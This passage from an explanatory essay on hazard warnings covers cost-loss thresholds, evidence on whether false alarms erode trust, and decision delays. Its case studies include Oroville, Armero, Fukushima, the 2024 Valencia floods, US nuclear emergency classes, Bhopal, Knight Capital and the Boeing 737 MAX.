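Performance measures can shift the threshold as well. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, note that the Weather Service evaluates forecasters and offices on their proportions of hits, misses and false alarms. Suppose that Finley, with his 1884 record, was considering one more alarm. The probability at which that alarm would improve his expected score depends on the measure:

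| Measure | An extra alarm improves the score if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 0% |
| Threat score | 19% |
| False alarm ratio | 28% |
| Percentage correct | 50% |

An official who sought only a low false alarm ratio would issue warnings only when the hazard was nearly certain. None of the four measures depends on C or L, so an office could score well on any of them and still warn too often or too seldom for the town it serves.

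Lim and colleagues report that since 2012 the false alarm ratio for American tornado warnings has fallen, but so have the probability of detection and the average lead time. An expert interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) said that forecasters' skill had not changed and that they were using "a higher threshold for warning". They accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms, which could be worthwhile if false alarms make people ignore later warnings.

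Officials sometimes have as much to fear from failing to warn as from a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that later reviewers judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière justified, although no major eruption followed, while failures to warn at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 drew lasting criticism. These are a few memorable cases, all at volcanoes already known to be dangerous. An official may be forgiven less readily for a false alarm about a hazard that her town has never experienced.

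### Waiting for better evidence

Besides warning or staying silent, the official can usually wait. In May 1884 Finley made forecasts at 7:00 in the morning for the next 16 hours and at 3:00 in the afternoon for the next eight. Three of his 22 morning alarms were right, compared with 8 of his 10 afternoon alarms. The numbers are small, and his eight-hour forecasts had done badly in March, so the time of day can't be the whole explanation. Still, one would expect better forecasts when the storms are eight hours closer. A farmer who waited for the afternoon alarm got a better forecast but lost most of the day to prepare.

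The cost-loss rule can include this choice. Suppose that in half an hour the engineers will know for certain whether the dam will break, but by then a warning would avoid only $2 million of harm instead of $5 million, because fewer people would get out. Waiting saves the cost of evacuating if the dam holds and loses $3 million if it breaks. Warning now is better when:

**p > C / (C + extra loss caused by waiting)**

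The option to wait raises the threshold from 4% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 3), or about 6%, and Monday's one-in-five probability is still well above it. If the half hour would add only $100,000 to the loss, the threshold would be 67% and the official should let the engineers finish. In practice, engineers rarely reach certainty in half an hour, which makes waiting less attractive than in this calculation. Before asking for confirmation, an official should therefore ask how much the delay would add to the loss, which is often easier to estimate than the probability of a breach.

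Earthquake early warning leaves almost no time to wait for more evidence. Damaging shaking travels at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so it reaches a town 35 kilometres from the start of the rupture in about ten seconds. If detecting the earthquake and delivering the alert take six seconds, people have about four seconds to get under a table. But a large earthquake begins as a small one and keeps growing as the fault breaks. If the system waits another five seconds to measure how large the earthquake becomes, the alert will arrive after the shaking has started.

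People close to the fault can therefore get a useful warning only if the system alerts them while the evidence is still weak, so they will often take cover for very light shaking. For most of them this is worthwhile, since C is a few seconds on the floor. C is much higher for a factory that needs a day to restart its production line, and the owner may sensibly want a higher threshold for the same signal. If the factory is close to the fault, it may then get no useful warning.

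More lead time isn't always better, even when the warning is just as accurate. Black and Ashley (2011) cite an earlier analysis in which the economists Simmons and Sutter found that tornado casualties fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes. Longer lead times were associated with more deaths than no warning at all, possibly because people decided the warning was false when no tornado came. Ugarov's survey suggests another reason. When he offered respondents a lead time of 40 minutes, fewer planned to shelter at home and more planned to look for information or drive away. Driving away is a good plan for someone in a mobile home, but probably a worse one for someone with a basement.

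### Do false alarms teach people to ignore warnings?

Officials often defend a high threshold by citing the old fear that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. After the Texas floods of July 2025, Gizmodo reported that experts had this concern about emergency alerts. The worry is reasonable, and Raymond Howard did ignore his first two alerts in Ingram, but someone asleep in bed may ignore an alert for many other reasons.

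The best-known evidence for the effect comes from deaths and injuries. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 that struck places with different false alarm ratios, controlling for differences such as tornado strength and lead time. Where the local ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher.

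The effect is large, and the study measured the outcome that matters most, but it didn't observe how people responded to warnings. Places where tornadoes are hard to see on radar might have both more false alarms and vaguer warnings, and people there could die because of the vagueness rather than the false alarms.

Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of each, and asked what they had done. The odds that a respondent had taken any protective action were about 18% lower where the county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher. The odds of sheltering, compared with doing nothing, were about 39% lower.

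The respondents didn't seem to know how often their warnings were wrong. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings were false alarms in most of the areas. Their ratings also did not predict their behaviour. People can learn from experience without being able to report it, but it is strange that a loss of trust would affect their behaviour and not their stated opinions.

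The study's design could also explain the result. The 804 people lived in only 17 places, so the false alarm ratio had at most 17 different values, and the events ranged from no tornado to some of the most violent tornadoes. If a few low-ratio counties happened to have the most frightening storms, their residents would have sheltered more for that reason. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

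Lim and colleagues did not find the effect in a much larger sample. In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and matched each respondent to the tornado record of their county over the previous five years. The average false alarm ratio was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. A county's ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning.

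Imprecision alone can't explain the difference from Trainor's result. Lim and colleagues' coefficients and p-values imply that a ten-point rise in the ratio is unlikely to lower the odds of acting by more than about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other, whereas Trainor and colleagues found a drop of 18%. Recall may explain some of the difference, since Lim's respondents were describing events that could be years old, while Trainor's had heard the warning within weeks. The effect may also flatten out in regions where nearly all warnings are false, if people there have already made up their minds.

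Lim's respondents estimated their local false alarm ratio at 39% on average, less than half the true figure, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual ratios. Those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 0.8% per percentage point. Perhaps people who shelter at every warning are more likely to notice when nothing happens. An earlier study by Jauernic and van den Broeke, which Lim and colleagues cite, found instead that people who thought false alarms were common sheltered less.

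When Lim and colleagues asked people how they feel after a false alarm, the largest changes were increases in relief and gratitude, and anger did not change. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. Respondents probably made themselves sound better than they are, but they did not seem to feel cheated.

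Experiments haven't settled whether false alarms make people less likely to comply with warnings. In 2015, LeClerc and Joslyn tested how false alarms in winter weather warnings affected people's decisions. PreventionWeb describes the experiment as the first evidence that false alarms reduce compliance, but Lim and colleagues cite it for finding that a lower false alarm ratio did not significantly increase compliance. Both descriptions could be right if only large differences in the ratio affect compliance.

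How often people hear the alarm probably matters too. Lim's respondents lived in counties that averaged about 12.6 tornado warnings in five years, or one every five months, so any distrust would build slowly. A driver or a control-room operator may hear several alarms in an hour, but even there the findings conflict. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored warning sounds whether the sounds were mostly reliable or mostly unreliable, while some earlier simulator studies found that drivers responded less when the system was less reliable.

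A real cry-wolf effect would justify raising the threshold, but often only slightly. Suppose, pessimistically, that one false evacuation of the town below the dam would make a tenth of its residents ignore the next warning, and that there is a one in ten chance of a real breach before they forget. The expected future loss is a tenth of a tenth of $5 million, or $50,000. Adding this to the cost of a false alarm raises the threshold from 4% to 5%. If a real breach were certain to come before they forgot, the threshold would be about 13%, still below Monday's 20%.

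## Who may issue a warning, and how long the decision takes

A threshold helps only if the person who sees the evidence can also act on it, and usually nobody can do both. The first signal reaches a technician on duty, but the legal power to warn the public belongs to an alerting authority, a person or body such as a sheriff, a governor or a minister. Before the signal reaches that authority, engineers interpret it and it is discussed in meetings.

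### The path of a signal

If a gauge at the town's dam gives a strange reading at 02:00 on a Sunday, the duty officer first has to work out who is responsible for dealing with it. His manual might assign seepage to the engineers and outside calls to the control room, without saying who decides that seepage has become an emergency. Everyone can then reasonably assume that someone else will decide. In *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation During the February 2017 Oroville Dam Event* (2018), Sorensen and Mileti describe officials on top of the dam discussing when the erosion should count as an emergency and who had the authority to declare one.

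When a duty officer wakes an engineer to report a threat, the engineer may ask for a second reading. Waiting for it does the engineer no harm but leaves everyone downstream with less time. Kavanagh, McCutcheon and colleagues studied this verification stage in *Life Loss Simulation Modelling* for Southern Rural Water, which owns seven large dams in Australia. The owner's staff detect the threat, verify it internally and call the emergency services, who handle most of what follows. Verification may go faster at dams where a keeper lives on site. The researchers' first simulations started this process so late in a flood that the population got little or no warning. They had overlooked the ordinary flood warnings that would already have gone out, and correcting this changed the range of simulated deaths.

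The next step is a meeting, which can't begin until someone finds the people it needs. At 02:00 on a Sunday, the official with authority may be asleep or away. Officials can be unavailable in the daytime too. At Oroville, on a Sunday afternoon, the Butte County sheriff had decided to take the rest of the day off and stopped at the command post only to thank the staff.

An official who is present and well informed may still hesitate for fear of overreacting. Mileti and Sorensen describe emergency managers who hold back warnings because they expect panic, a loss of trust after a false alarm, or car crashes during the evacuation. They call all three beliefs myths. They point out that accidents decrease in most evacuations because traffic moves slowly and mostly in one direction. They dismiss the loss of trust too firmly, since research on false alarms is mixed.

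### Delays at dams

Sorensen and Mileti are among the few researchers who have measured issuance delay. For Oroville, they interviewed the sheriffs of the three counties that evacuated. They divided the delay into the time each county took to decide and the time it then took to send the first message. The clock times are best estimates.

| County | Notified | Decided | First message | Minutes to decide | Minutes to send | Total |
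|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butte (next to the dam) | 15:30 | 15:50 | 16:21 | 20 | 31 | 51 |
| Yuba (downstream) | 16:00 | 16:45 | 17:33 | 45 | 48 | 93 |
| Sutter (downstream) | 17:00 | 17:50 | 18:03 | 50 | 13 | 63 |

Butte County took longer to send its warning than to decide on it. Nobody had written a message in advance, which probably added 15 to 20 minutes. The only flood map at the command post showed a collapse of the whole dam, so the sheriff and the dam officials had to estimate which areas a spillway failure would flood. Yuba County's system for sending messages over several channels failed. Sutter County lost little time at this stage because its equipment worked and it could follow the text that Butte had already sent.

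During the meeting, engineers told the Butte sheriff that he had about an hour before the spillway might fail. He asked whether anyone could give him a reason not to evacuate, and nobody did. The question helped by putting the burden of proof on those who wanted to wait. Even so, only about half an hour was left by the time the message went out.

Sorensen and Mileti also start counting only when the official learns of the danger. In Butte's case, geologists had already been worried about the erosion for an hour and a half by then. Butte's message took 141 minutes from their first concern, and a study that measures only how fast officials decide would miss most of this delay.

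Other events had longer delays. At the Baldwin Hills reservoir in Los Angeles in 1963, staff noticed seepage at 11:15, officials decided to evacuate at 13:45 and the dam failed at 15:38, according to *Description & Background*, a page on dam incidents. The decision took two and a half hours and left just under two for the evacuation. For hurricanes, *Community Response to Hurricane Threat* measured how long local officials waited to issue evacuation warnings after a federal hurricane watch or warning, and found delays spread over 85 hours. A county that expects a hurricane in three days has time to wait, so the spread reflects differences in officials' timing more than wasted time.

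Mileti and Sorensen's guide has a checklist of arrangements that shorten the delay. Besides written triggers, it includes a named deputy, a procedure for nights and weekends, a backup line to the dam's operator, as few decision-makers as possible, and legal authority for the people responsible for issuing warnings. At Oroville, none of the three counties had prepared messages or thresholds linking a type of failure to an evacuation. Butte, the only county with a single decision-maker, had the shortest delay, but it was also in the most danger and its sheriff was already in the room. Sorensen and Mileti say that three cases are too few to estimate the effect of any one factor.

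### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

Nevado del Ruiz is an ice-capped volcano in Colombia. In 1845 a mudflow from it killed about 1,000 people in the Lagunillas valley, according to Scientific American's *November 13, 1985*. The town of Armero later grew up at the mouth of that valley. The volcano became restless in November 1984, and on 7 October 1985 Colombian geologists presented a hazard map that showed Armero in the path of future mudflows.

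| 13 November 1985 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 15:05 | A steam explosion throws out ash, which later falls on Armero |
| About 17:00 | The regional emergency committee meets in Ibagué, the provincial capital |
| About 19:00 | The meeting ends, and members ask the Red Cross to have Armero evacuated |
| About 21:08 | The main eruption begins and melts part of the ice cap |
| About 23:30 | The mudflow reaches Armero |

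The 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia killed about 23,000 people, most of them in Armero. The mudflows moved at about 30 kilometres an hour, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, so the town had more than two hours after the eruption began. If officials had needed 30 minutes to assess the eruption and decide, the message 30 minutes to spread at night, and residents 45 minutes to walk to higher ground, there would still have been over half an hour to spare. But local radio had told residents during the evening to stay calm and indoors. A storm had also cut the electricity, and accounts differ on whether the evacuation request reached the town's officials.

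In *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, the geologist Barry Voight (1990) reconstructs the year before the disaster. He blames misjudgement, indecision and bureaucratic short-sightedness rather than faulty technology or an unusually large eruption. In his account, the authorities put off acting until the last possible minute because they did not want to bear the economic and political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

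Evacuating Armero on the day the map came out would have kept some 29,000 people from their homes for more than five weeks before anything happened, and nobody could have told them when they would return. Waiting was therefore defensible in October. But a plan to wait until the last minute requires someone watching the volcano at night, a communication link to the town that works in a storm, and an official who can order an evacuation without another meeting. The authorities waited without any of these arrangements, which would have made the risk reasonable.

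### Fukushima, 2011

Japan's System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information (SPEEDI) was a computer system for forecasting where radioactive material from a damaged reactor would go. It divided the country into squares 250 metres wide, according to The Japan Times' *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012). SPEEDI began forecasting on the afternoon that an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

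| March 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11th, 14:46 | The earthquake strikes, and the tsunami cuts the plant's power within the hour |
| 11th, 16:45 | TEPCO, the operator, reports a nuclear emergency to the government |
| 11th, about 17:00 | SPEEDI begins hourly forecasts |
| 11th, 19:03 | The government declares a nuclear emergency |
| 11th, 21:23 | It orders people within 3 km to evacuate |
| 12th, 05:44 | It extends the order to 10 km |
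| 12th, 15:36 | An explosion wrecks the building of reactor 1 |
| 12th, 18:25 | The government extends the order to 20 km |
| 23rd | The Nuclear Safety Commission publishes SPEEDI results |

Japan's government drew circular evacuation zones around the Fukushima plant, although wind does not spread radioactive material evenly in all directions. An investigation led by Yotaro Hatamura found that the 20-kilometre evacuation order sent some residents to places with more radiation, according to UPI's *Report criticizes Fukushima evacuations* (2011). *Science ministry admits failings in handling of SPEEDI data* describes how many people fled to areas under the plume before the SPEEDI results were released.

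Prime Minister Naoto Kan, who headed the response, received his first fallout estimates 11 days after the explosion. He told parliament, "I had no idea what sort of information was available," according to Associated Press reporting carried by Bellona (2011). Hatamura's panel alleged that officials had declined to send the data to Kan's crisis team. The science ministry later investigated its own conduct and could not establish whether its officials had ever discussed releasing the forecasts for use in evacuations. If they never did, nobody decided to withhold the forecasts from the public, since several bodies had them and each could assume that releasing them was another's job.

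Experts disagree about how much the forecasts would have helped. SPEEDI needed data on how much radioactive material was escaping, but the disaster had damaged the monitoring equipment and TEPCO supplied no readings of its own. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, dismissed the results as "a mere weather report". The government's investigation committee thought the forecasts could still have helped local authorities, while NAIIC, the commission appointed by Japan's parliament, judged them of limited use for evacuation decisions.

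Without a release rate, SPEEDI could not estimate anyone's dose, but it could show which way a release would drift at a given hour. That would have helped a mayor choose between two roads, so Madarame's objection that it was "a mere weather report" is weaker than he intended. NAIIC's doubt is harder to answer, because the wind shifted during those days and nobody knew when the next large release would come. A forecast for the wrong hour could have sent people the wrong way. Someone should have weighed that risk, but apparently no one was assigned to do so.

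### Valencia, 2024

On 29 October 2024 floods killed 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The country's weather agency, AEMET, had raised its rain warning for parts of the province to red, the highest level, that morning. The regional government sent its first phone alert more than twelve hours later. Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge investigating the deaths, has reconstructed the afternoon in several court orders. Most of the times below come from two reports, Ferrer's *¿Qué pasó con el Es_Alert?* (2026) and El Periódico's *La jueza de la dana cerca a Pradas y dice que el* (2026).

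| 29 October 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 07:30 | AEMET raises its rain warning to red |
| 17:00 | The regional emergency committee convenes |
| 17:20 | Jorge Suárez, the deputy director of emergencies, raises the option of a phone alert |
| 17:45 | He reads out a draft recommending that people go to high ground immediately |
| 18:00 | Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge, suspends the meeting to consider the options |
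| 18:38 | A technician emails a draft telling people to stay at home |
| 19:08 | "Stay at home" becomes "avoid travel" |
| 20:11 | The first alert goes out |
| 20:57 | The second alert goes out |

The technology accounted for almost none of this delay. A technician working from home took 2 minutes and 36 seconds to cancel a draft in Spanish and English, then validate and send the 20:11 message. The committee had taken 2 hours and 51 minutes from Suárez's first mention of the alert.

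The judge lists several causes. Officials debated the language of the text, including whether to write "València" with its accent, though they testified that this took only minutes. Pradas doubted whether she could legally tell people to stay at home, and Suárez assured her that she could. The regional president's chief of staff, José Manuel Cuenca, urged her by message not to confine the whole province. Pradas said she would seek legal advice, but according to the judge, she did not consult the regional government's lawyers directly.

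Suárez's draft only recommended going to high ground, and a recommendation does not need the same powers as an order. Whether a minister may confine people to their homes is a reasonable question for a lawyer, but it was partly irrelevant to the draft.

Unlike at Fukushima, the law was clear about who was in charge. Pradas headed the emergency response and chaired the committee, and the alert needed no approval from the national government. She has said the alert was entirely a matter for the technicians. The judge rejects this, citing video in which Pradas dictates part of the text and asks to see the next message before it goes out. Cuatro's *Los demoledores autos de la juez de la DANA* (2025) reports that the judge has also criticised Pradas's deputy, Emilio Argüeso, for shifting responsibility onto the weather agency, the river authority and others.

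Pradas and Argüeso were still under investigation in September 2026, according to Levante-EMV's *La jueza de la dana cree que la "tesis exculpatoria" de Mazón* (2026). The regional high court had declined to investigate Carlos Mazón, then president, because he had no legal duty as guarantor of public safety that day. Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios" de que las muertes* (2026) reports that in October the investigating judge found "clear indications" that deaths in La Torre, a district on the edge of Valencia city, could have been avoided. She wrote that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented them by carrying out their duties, according to El Salto's *La jueza de la dana apunta a Pradas y Argüeso como posibles* (2026). Her findings are not a trial verdict.

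Most of the victims died before 20:11, according to El País' *La jueza rechaza el recurso de Pradas y mantiene su prueba caligráfica* (2026). Mazón's lawyers argue that the alert would not have saved most of those who died later either, because it did not tell people to go upstairs. The judge replied that this only strengthens the case against Pradas. She believes that Suárez's draft, sent at 17:20, would have been fully effective. That is too confident, since some people ignore any alert, but an instruction to climb was at least the right one, because people were dying in garages, cars and ground-floor rooms.

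The three hours that the judge examines are also less than a third of the time between AEMET's red warning that morning and the committee's first meeting. The red warning was for rain, but some of the places that flooded had little or none. Mileti and Sorensen list a lack of rain in the threatened area among the things that slow officials down. The lack of rain also gave residents little reason to suspect a flood. The judge calls it incomprehensible that officials did not warn them by other means before the phone alert.

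### Nuclear plants in the United States

American nuclear plants largely settle in advance who may issue a warning and how long the decision may take. At about 04:00 on 28 March 1979, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began losing cooling water through a stuck valve. The plant declared a site emergency shortly before 07:00 and a general emergency at about 07:24. Part of the delay came from operators misreading their instruments, which no rule about authority would have prevented. The following year, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rewrote its emergency planning rules.

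Every plant now uses four emergency classes. For each class it keeps a list of instrument readings and events that put the plant in that class, known as emergency action levels. The plant writes them, the NRC reviews them and the state and local authorities see them, all before any accident. Typical levels for a loss of electricity, which a reactor needs for cooling, run as follows:

| Class | Typical trigger |
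|---|---|
| Unusual Event | The plant loses all power from the outside grid for 15 minutes |
| Alert | Only one source of power remains for 15 minutes |
| Site Area Emergency | The plant loses all alternating-current power for 15 minutes |
| General Emergency | The same loss, with little prospect of restoring power within a period fixed in advance |

("Alert" here is the name of a class and does not mean that a siren sounds.)

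Once the control room has readings above one of these levels, the plant must be able to declare the emergency within 15 minutes and notify state and local authorities within another 15. In a General Emergency, it must also recommend a protective action, such as evacuating the nearest areas. There is always someone on shift with the authority to do all this without calling the company's management first.

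This removes most of the causes of delay in the earlier cases. The shift manager is clearly responsible for the decision, doesn't need to convene a meeting, and has at most 15 minutes to confirm a reading. He also has less reason to fear blame. An official who orders an evacuation on her own judgement may have to defend it for years, whereas a shift manager who declares an emergency too early can cite the list, and declaring too late breaks a federal rule. The cost-loss question of how much evidence is enough still matters, but engineers answer it in advance, with months to debate it. The lists also let the shift manager declare an emergency on his own judgement when something happens that nobody foresaw.

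The system is expensive. Each plant needs qualified people on every shift and others who can reach the site quickly. Each plant also holds a full exercise with state and local authorities every two years and smaller drills in between. The NRC tracks the share of declarations, notifications and recommendations that are both accurate and on time, in drills and real events, and increases its scrutiny of a plant that falls below 90%. Declaring too high a class also counts as an error, which discourages shift managers from always choosing the highest to protect themselves.

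Fixed triggers also produce false declarations. A faulty sensor can lead a plant to declare an emergency class that its real condition does not justify, and plants sometimes retract a declaration after checking. The lower classes limit the disruption, because an Unusual Event requires no action from the public and takes mainly phone calls and staff time. A town whose only possible response is full evacuation cannot start with a less disruptive step.

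The evidence that the system works comes mainly from drills and minor events, because no American plant has declared a General Emergency since Three Mile Island. Reactors also suit fixed triggers unusually well because they have thousands of instruments and engineers have spent decades listing the ways they can fail. At Oroville, the emergency spillway had never been used and the geologists did not know how fast the hillside below it would erode, so writing a precise trigger beforehand would have been much harder.

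The 15-minute limits apply to the plant but not to the governor or county officials, who decide whether to evacuate. At Three Mile Island, the governor did not advise pregnant women and young children nearby to leave until 30 March, two days after the accident began. In 2011, Japan's law required operators to report an emergency when a plant met set conditions. TEPCO made that report two hours after the earthquake, but the prime minister had to make the formal declaration, which took another two hours and 18 minutes.

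## When the firm that causes the hazard also sees it first

The staff of an American nuclear plant can declare an emergency within 15 minutes partly because they read the instruments themselves. The state therefore learns of the emergency only when the plant reports it. Most natural hazards are different. A weather service doesn't cause the storm and loses nothing by announcing it. At a chemical plant or a trading firm, the operator (the firm or agency that runs the hazardous system) owns the sensors and logs and employs the engineers who can interpret them.

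A warning also brings the operator lost output, alarmed customers and sometimes lawsuits, while most of the harm from a disaster falls on other people. Suppose that shutting a plant and sounding the siren would cost the firm $1 million and avoid $50 million of harm if disaster struck, and that nobody else bears any cost. By the cost-loss rule, the warning is worth giving for the town as a whole if the probability of disaster is above 2%. If the firm expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, its own threshold is 20%. The share it pays depends on liability law.

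The operator's false alarms are public, but if it sees a sign of danger, stays silent and gets lucky, outsiders usually never learn that there was a sign.

### Bhopal, 1984

*Bhopal Plant Disaster* (Peterson, 2008) describes a pesticide plant in central India that was losing money and running at about a fifth of its capacity. Its owner, Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, was preparing to sell it. The plant stored methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that evaporates easily. Union Carbide had recommended three supervisors and twelve workers per shift for the unit that made the chemical, but by 1984 each shift had one supervisor and six workers.

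The plant had shown signs of danger for years. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014) lists a gas leak that killed a worker in December 1981, four toxic releases in 1982, and another death in January 1984. In May 1982, engineers from the American parent company audited the plant and reported leaks, corroded pipes and too few pressure gauges. They did not oppose an existing plan to switch off the refrigeration that kept the methyl isocyanate cold. Once the refrigeration was off, the high-temperature alarms rang constantly, so staff disconnected them.

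Some of these leaks reached people outside the plant. The French ministry counts several neighbours among those poisoned in October 1982. Chemistry World cites the journalist Keswani's report that a leak that month affected thousands of residents of a nearby slum. Workers protested about safety that year, but the protests ended after two union representatives lost their jobs.

On the night of the disaster, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate and started a runaway reaction. Most of the times below come from Peterson, and the last comes from the French ministry.

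| 2–3 December 1984 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 23:00 | The tank's pressure reads 25 psi, up from 2 earlier, but still in the normal range |
| About 23:30 | Workers smell gas and find a small leak |
| About 00:30 | The pressure reads 55 psi, well above the limit |
| About 00:40 | The plant supervisor learns of the problem, and the sirens sound |
| A few minutes later | Staff turn off the siren that people outside can hear |
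| About 01:00 | Nearby residents begin to smell gas |
| About 02:30 | The public siren sounds again, as the leak is ending |

According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The World's Deadliest Industrial Disaster Exposed 500,000 People to Toxic Gas*, a supervisor dismissed the 23:30 report as a water leak and said he would deal with it later. A small leak was weak evidence at a plant that leaked often, but the pressure reading an hour later was stronger evidence. The gas then escaped for about two hours and drifted more than three kilometres on a weak wind. People living beside the factory wall had almost no time, but a siren that kept sounding from 00:40 could have woken many people further away.

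Company procedure reportedly called for turning the public siren off quickly so that small leaks would not alarm the neighbourhood. Sources differ on how long it sounded. *Beyond Belief*, by the survivors' campaign group Bhopal Medical Appeal, describes staff turning it off immediately and leaving it off for two hours.

Even a continuous siren would have warned residents only that something was wrong. In *35 years of Bhopal gas tragedy*, written 15 days after the leak, Agarwal describes people running in every direction because nobody could tell them which way was safe. Ramnarayan Jadav, a city driver, smelled gas at about 23:30 and stayed for at least another 45 minutes. He said that about that much gas leaked every eight days and that it always cleared. This resembles the cry-wolf effect, except that the earlier leaks were real and the company had never explained how a dangerous one would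 differ.

The first patient reached Hamidia Hospital at 1:15, and by 2:30 there were 4,000. According to Peterson, when doctors asked the company's medical officers about the gas, the officers gave them little specific information and played down the danger. The campaigners also accuse Union Carbide of withholding its own studies of the chemical's effects. The company could not have told the doctors everything, since the exact composition of the cloud is still unknown. But the company, unlike the doctors, knew what it had stored in the tank.

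The official death toll is 3,787, and other estimates are several times higher.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a software error. The details come from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

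The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new program for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had been installing code for it on the eight servers that sent its orders to market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Knight had also moved the code that counted completed trades in 2005, so Power Peg could not stop when it had filled an order.

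At about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system began sending staff automated emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived, so the firm did not use its lead time of about 89 minutes.

The SEC believes that monitoring these emails could have prevented the loss. That is plausible, since taking one server offline is quick. But an email saying that an old function is "disabled" sounds reassuring, and only someone who knew the history of the code would have understood it. The 97 emails are also much easier to notice in a legal document than they would have been in an inbox.

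When the market opened, 212 customer orders set off more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw enormous positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not show limits or send alerts. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

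Most of the known loss was Knight's own, although some outsiders got worse prices and others got better ones. The firm had no reason to suppress the emails and did not try to. It missed the warning because nobody there had the job of reading them, not because of a conflict of interest.

Since July 2011, a federal rule had required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. Their review listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

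### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

Boeing also had an early sign that pilots might not cope with a failure. In a simulator in late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, assumes that pilots respond to this kind of fault in about four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure,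 found no evidence that Boeing had shared the result with the FAA or airlines. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which severely criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, but Boeing itself could not find a record that it had told the FAA.

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond if the software pushed the nose down. On 3 December it assessed the risk using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. In outline, the method multiplies the amount of future flying by how often the fault will occur and by the chance that it will cause a crash. The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a 30-year life. It also assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The FAA projected more than 15 further crashes and over 2,900 deaths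 if nobody fixed MCAS.

The aircraft kept flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board.

The FAA's prediction of 15 crashes covered three decades without a repair, as Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) notes, but the agency expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. The much lower risk over that shorter period may help explain why the FAA did not ground the aircraft, and it can be roughly estimated. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15 crashes mean one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. The fleet grew from about 240 at the first crash to 387 at the second. At that pace, it would have averaged around 400 over the eight months to the end of July, or about 270 aircraft-years. The expected number of crashes before the fix was therefore about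 0.03.

The estimate depends heavily on how many crews fail to respond in time:

| Crews who fail to respond in time | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 1.4 |

A 3% chance of a crash may have seemed tolerable compared with the cost of grounding hundreds of aircraft for months, but a 30% chance would not have. The assumption about pilots was therefore the most important part of the model. Boeing's test pilot would have counted as one of the failures.

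The first crash was also evidence against the assumption. The aircraft had been in passenger service for only 17 months, and at one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, the chance of a crash by then was about 2%. The FAA could reply that the Lion Air pilots had not received its directive. According to Aerospace America, Steve Dickson, who later headed the agency, defended the decision by saying the FAA had believed the directive was sufficient. But a written reminder gives little reason to expect 99 crews in 100 to react within seconds while several alarms are sounding.

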